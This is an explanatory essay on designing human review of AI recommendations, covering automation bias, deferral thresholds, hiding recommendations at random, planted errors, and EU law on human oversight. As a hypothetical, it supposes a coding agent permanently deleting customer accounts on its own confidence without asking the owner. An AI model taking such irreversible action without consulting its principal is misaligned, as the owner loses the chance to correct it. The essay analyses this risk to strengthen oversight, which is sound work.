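The AI's view helped people who had to decide every case. But when the AI had already decided the cases it was confident about, showing people its view of the uncertain cases that remained added only 0.2 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Within that middle range, V stays between about 62% and 69%, so whether a person sees 0.45 or 0.6 makes little difference.

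Hiding the AI's view on the hard cases therefore seems to lose almost no accuracy, which helps an operator who wants independent answers. But the participants saw probabilities, not recommendations, and the method assumes that the wording of the AI's view doesn't matter. The bail judges in Kentucky and the veterinary radiologists both responded to the label itself as well as the prediction behind it. A "(Recommended)" label on the hard cases could therefore affect people's judgment more than these probabilities did, for better or worse.

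Crowding-out occurred but was small. People who saw the AI's probability spent about 8% less time on each statement and clicked the search link for 37% of statements instead of 42%. They cut back most when the AI was confident. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the reduced effort made people's own judgments, before they were combined with the AI's, about 0.1 percentage points less accurate overall and 2.7 points less accurate on statements the AI rated as very probably false.

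The larger problem was overconfidence. Statements that participants called certainly false were true 29% of the time. Correcting their overconfidence would have raised accuracy by an estimated 1.7 points, while getting them to weight the AI's view properly would have added only 0.1. The radiologists who read chest X-rays underweighted the AI but weren't overconfident, so an operator can't assume the same advice about trust will suit both kinds of reviewer.

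People play a smaller role in this design as AI improves. Agarwal and colleagues reran the calculation with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, which was right on 86.4% of the statements when it could search the web. The best policy would send people 13.9% of the statements, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, and would raise accuracy by only 0.4 points. Having people decide everything with Sol's help would lower accuracy to 83.0%. These are predictions from the 2024 curve, and nobody has tested them on new participants.

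### Confident mistakes

A policy that maximizes accuracy can be a poor check on the system, because nobody reviews the cases where the system's confidence is high. The published figures imply that under the best of the five policies, the AI misjudged roughly nine of every 100 statements without a person seeing them.

In the shop, the coding agent may be 95% sure that nobody needs the inactive accounts, because nothing in the code mentions a tax audit. Even if that figure is calibrated, one in 20 such deletions will be wrong, and this could be one of them. Under the rule, the agent would delete the accounts without asking the only person who knows about the audit.

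The rule also treats all mistakes as equally bad, although an operator can change that. Suppose that a wrong deletion does k times as much harm as a needless archiving, and that the reviewer in the running example is right 75% of the time however sure the system is. If the system is right to recommend deletion with probability x, letting it act alone has an expected harm of k(1 − x). The reviewer would let through a quarter of the wrong deletions and block a quarter of the right ones, for an expected harm of 0.25k(1 − x) + 0.25x. The system should act alone only if its expected harm is lower, which works out as

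x > 3k / (3k + 1)

The threshold is 75% if both mistakes are equally bad, 90% if a wrong deletion is three times as bad, and 99.7% if it is 100 times as bad. At the highest threshold, the operator also has to know that "99.7%" doesn't really mean 99%, and would need about 1,000 past deletions with known outcomes to tell the difference.

One remedy is to also send reviewers a random sample of the cases the system is confident about. The European Data Protection Supervisor's brief *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) recommends sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the system is unsure. It also warns that reviewers usually see sampled decisions only after they have taken effect, and that sampling doesn't help people whose cases aren't picked. A coding agent can avoid the first problem by waiting for the owner's answer before it carries out a sampled deletion.

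Whether to ask a person also depends on how valuable their time is at that moment. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) treats three decisions together: whether to ask a person, what to show them, and how to combine their answer with the AI's. The total loss is the error in the final answer, plus a penalty if the system asks. The method learns from past exchanges how people respond to each display. An operator could then raise the penalty at night, for example, and get a new policy without retraining the model. In three sets of tests, one with simulated people, the resulting policies did about as well as the alternatives or better.

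But the past exchanges have to cover the displays the operator is considering. If every query so far has carried a recommendation, the operator can't tell from the records how people would answer without one.

### Hiding the recommendation at random

Random withholding fills that gap. Suppose the system in the running example sends 1,000 queries, with the recommendation hidden on 100 chosen at random. The reviewer's answer differs from the hidden recommendation in 35% of those 100 cases, and from the visible recommendation in about 3.5% of the other 900.

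If the reviewer copies a share d of the visible recommendations and treats the remaining queries as though they had none, the disagreement rate falls from 35% to (1 − d) × 35%. The deference rate is therefore

d = 1 − 3.5/35 = 90%

With these sample sizes, the plausible range runs from about 85% to 94%. Much of the uncertainty comes from the 900 ordinary queries, because disagreements there are rare. Hiding the recommendation on only 50 queries would widen the range slightly, to 83% to 94%. For a reviewer who defers half the time, hiding 100 recommendations would leave a much wider range, about 32% to 63%.

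The calculation is valid only if the system chooses at random which recommendations to hide. If it hid them whenever its confidence was low, the hidden cases would be harder, and the reviewer would disagree more often for that reason. When the agent hides the label, it also has to shuffle the options and leave out any remark that reveals its preference. Codex and Claude Code list the favored option first, so the order would reveal the recommendation even without the label.

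The reviewer must also behave normally on queries without a recommendation. After nine recommendations in a row, a reviewer may notice that the tenth query lacks one and take unusual care over it. If that extra care produced more disagreement, the estimated deference rate would be too high. The reviewer may also have lost the habit of looking things up, and guess.

A reviewer who studied every case but objected only when very sure could produce the same figures as one who copied 90% of the recommendations, so even a perfect experiment wouldn't show that the copying had happened. The reviewer described earlier, who defers on the 60 questions where they are mostly guessing, disagrees with 9.2 recommendations in 100, so the formula would put their deference rate at 74% instead of 60%. Yet that reviewer's answers carry more independent information than those of someone who never defers.

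To tell these reviewers apart, an operator needs to know how often they are right when they disagree with the recommendation. The reviewer who copies at random is right in 43% of disagreements, whether or not the recommendation is visible. The reviewer who defers only when they would otherwise guess is right in 83% of disagreements when the recommendation is visible, so a low rate of disagreement is much less worrying for that reviewer.

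Hiding a recommendation makes review slower. In an invented example, a reviewer takes 120 seconds to answer a query without a recommendation and 20 seconds to answer one with a recommendation.

| Recommendations hidden | Time for 1,000 queries | Share of the possible saving kept |
|---|---|---|
| All | 33.3 hours | 0% |
| 10% | 8.3 hours | 90% |
| None | 5.6 hours | 100% |

Hiding 10% of recommendations keeps 90% of the time saved, but the reviewer works 50% longer than with none hidden. The real increase could be far smaller. In the fact-checking experiment, people spent less than four extra seconds on a statement when they weren't shown the AI's view.

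Those extra hours give the operator a lot of independent information. At a deference rate of 90%, the 100 unaided answers carry about 12 bits in total and the 900 ordinary answers carry about 6, so a tenth of the queries provides two thirds of what the operator learns from the reviewer.

The unaided answers are right 75% of the time instead of 79.5%. To avoid the extra mistakes, the operator can use the judgment-first order on that random tenth of queries, then use the first answer for the measurement and the revised one to decide the case.

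### Planting errors

Withholding recommendations measures how much they change people's answers, but an operator may also want to know how many dangerous requests reviewers approve. If only one request in 1,000 is dangerous, waiting for real ones would take too long. The operator can instead plant an error, which is a wrong recommendation or dangerous request that has no real effect if the reviewer approves it.

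Airports routinely do this with software called Threat Image Projection, which inserts realistic but fictional threats into X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable moments. According to EDPS, screeners learn at once whether they caught or missed each one, and this keeps them alert. The EDPS brief gives no detection rates, so it is evidence that planted errors are practical, but not that they help screeners find more real weapons. The laboratory research on rare targets gives planted errors some support, but it also links them to more false alarms.

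A planted error is most informative when some people handle the same case without a recommendation. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, describe a 1992 flight simulator study in which an automated checklist recommended shutting down the wrong engine during a fire. Of the pilots who used it, 75% shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% of those who used a traditional checklist. Without the second group, the study could not have shown how much of the 75% was due to the automated advice and how much to the difficulty of handling an engine fire.

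An operator of coding agents could do the same by planting each dangerous option in two versions, one with the label "(Recommended)" and one with a neutral list. Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers lacked this comparison. With 200 planted errors in each version, the operator would probably detect a rise in the catch rate from 14% to 26%.

The log should also record whether the reviewer opened the evidence. Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak automation bias, in which people don't look at evidence that contradicts the system, from strong automation bias, in which they see it and follow the system anyway. An owner who never opened the order history may need an easier way to reach it. If the owner read it and still approved the deletion, the operator should instead look at how much authority the recommendation seems to carry.

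A small number of planted errors gives only a rough estimate of one reviewer's catch rate. A reviewer who catches 3 out of 20 could have a true catch rate anywhere from 3% to 38%, and one who catches 30 out of 30 could still be missing up to a tenth of such errors. The estimate also applies only to errors like the planted ones. In the experiment with company emissions figures, workers caught typos far more often than errors that required knowing the reporting rules, so an operator who planted only typos would overestimate how many errors reviewers catch overall.

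Planted errors also take time and attention to review, and a reviewer who becomes more suspicious will refuse more harmless requests. In the earlier example with ten dangerous requests in 1,000, a reviewer who moved from the raised threshold back to the original one would catch about six more dangerous requests and block about 238 more safe ones. That is worthwhile if a dangerous command could erase a company's database, but probably not if the agent works in a sandbox.

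The effect on trust is harder to predict. Reviewers who know that the agent sometimes recommends a wrong answer on purpose may start to doubt its good recommendations. They may also mistake a real attack for a test and reject it without reporting it. Telling reviewers in advance that tests will happen, and revealing each test right after they answer, should limit both problems. These problems are plausible guesses, which an operator can check by tracking whether false alarms rise and whether reviewers still report real incidents.

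### What the law requires

European law has begun to address whether human review has any effect. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those that identify people remotely from biometric data. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must supply these systems in a way that enables overseers "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on their output, particularly when the systems give recommendations. Overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse the output.

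These duties don't apply yet. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because the technical standards were late. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems used for the high-risk purposes listed in Annex III of the Act, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products. A coding agent that tidies a small shop's database is unlikely to count as high-risk.

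Making overseers aware of over-reliance may not prevent it. In the fact-checking study at Google DeepMind, warnings didn't. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act, by focusing on providers, doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A provider could supply training about over-reliance and still keep the "(Recommended)" label.

Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, although the law allows exceptions for police, border and asylum authorities. When independent judgment matters most, the EDPS recommends a parallel check in which neither person knows the other's decision.

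Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, which gives companies a reason to put a person somewhere in the process. The Court of Justice of the European Union limited companies' ability to avoid the restriction this way in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA calculated how likely people were to repay their debts, and banks used the results to decide on loans.

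According to the law firm Michalsons, the court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, identifies the deciding fact as the bank's refusal of a loan "in almost all cases" because of a low score. The score was only a prediction, with no recommendation attached, but the ruling depended on how the bank used it.

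In *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, Spain's data protection authority (AEPD) quotes EU guidelines that set a similar test. If someone routinely applies a system's output "without any actual influence on the result", the decision still counts as solely automated. An operator therefore has a legal reason to find out whether its reviewers change anything.

It is hard to tell from ordinary records whether human review works. Spanish police, for example, use a system called VioGén to assess the risk of domestic violence. EDPS cites an external audit which found that officers followed VioGén's recommendations in 95% of cases. EDPS says this could reflect trust in the system but raises doubts about whether officers were using their own judgment.

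The agreement rate alone can't settle those doubts, because officers could reach 95% either by copying the system or by judging very accurately themselves. Hiding the recommendation in some cases would show which is happening, but leaving an officer without a warning about a violent partner could be dangerous. It would be safer to have officers record their own assessment in a random sample of cases before they see the system's. EDPS likewise suggests that auditors examine whether operators should judge before they see the output.

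A low rate of overrides can also mean that people don't feel free to object. Advisers in Poland's employment service had the formal power to override an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three groups. But EDPS reports that they had too much work and too little guidance, and that some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. A test of the advisers' judgment would have missed this pressure from managers. A planted error can reveal it if the operator follows the objection through and checks whether it would have stopped the decision.

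### Matching the query to the use of the answer

EDPS (2026) advises more formal and fail-safe oversight where a decision poses a high risk to people, and lighter methods elsewhere. A query's design should also depend on which of the four uses its answer will serve. "Tested" in this table means that an experiment compared the design with an alternative, though the experiment may not have involved coding agents.

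| Use of the answer | Query design | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding the case | AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest | Tested | Most accurate of the policies tried by Agarwal and colleagues |
| Deciding the case | If people must decide everything, show them the AI's probability | Tested | Accuracy rose from 68.9% to 72.3% in the same experiment |
| Catching mistakes | Show evidence without a verdict | Tested | Helped fact-checkers when the AI was right, with no harm when it was wrong |
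| Catching mistakes | Let one objection stop an action that nobody can undo | Inference | Follows from the harm calculations in the running example |
| Catching mistakes | Plant errors, with and without a recommendation | Inference | Airports plant threats, but their benefit for reviewers of agents is unknown |
| Supplying what only the human knows | Ask an open question first, and don't treat silence as consent | Inference | The agent has no basis for recommending an answer it can't find out |
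| Serving as a label | Record the answer before showing the recommendation | Tested | Wrong advice shown first made people's own verdicts much less accurate |
| Serving as a label | Hide the recommendation on a random 10% of queries | Inference | The method is standard, but the best share depends on time and stakes |

The hardest cases are those where one answer has to serve several purposes. In the question about the 1,200 accounts, the owner's answer determines what happens to the records, serves as a check on the agent's plan and supplies a fact that isn't in the code. The agent could settle on a recommendation without showing it, then ask whether anyone still needs the old orders. The owner would see that the accounts hold 4,300 orders and some store credit, then choose whether to archive or delete the accounts. Neither option would be marked as recommended, and there would be room for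 a comment. The agent would reveal its recommendation only after the owner had chosen, and would delete the accounts only if that choice was deletion.

This might take the owner two minutes instead of a few seconds, so it makes sense for permanent deletions but not for renaming a file. An operator can also reduce the number of such questions by making actions reversible. If the agent archives the accounts for 30 days before deleting them, and the owner can restore them at any point, a wrong decision does much less harm. In the running example, if a wrong decision did three times as much harm as a needless archiving, rather than 100 times as much, the agent would need 90% confidence to act alone instead of 99.7%.
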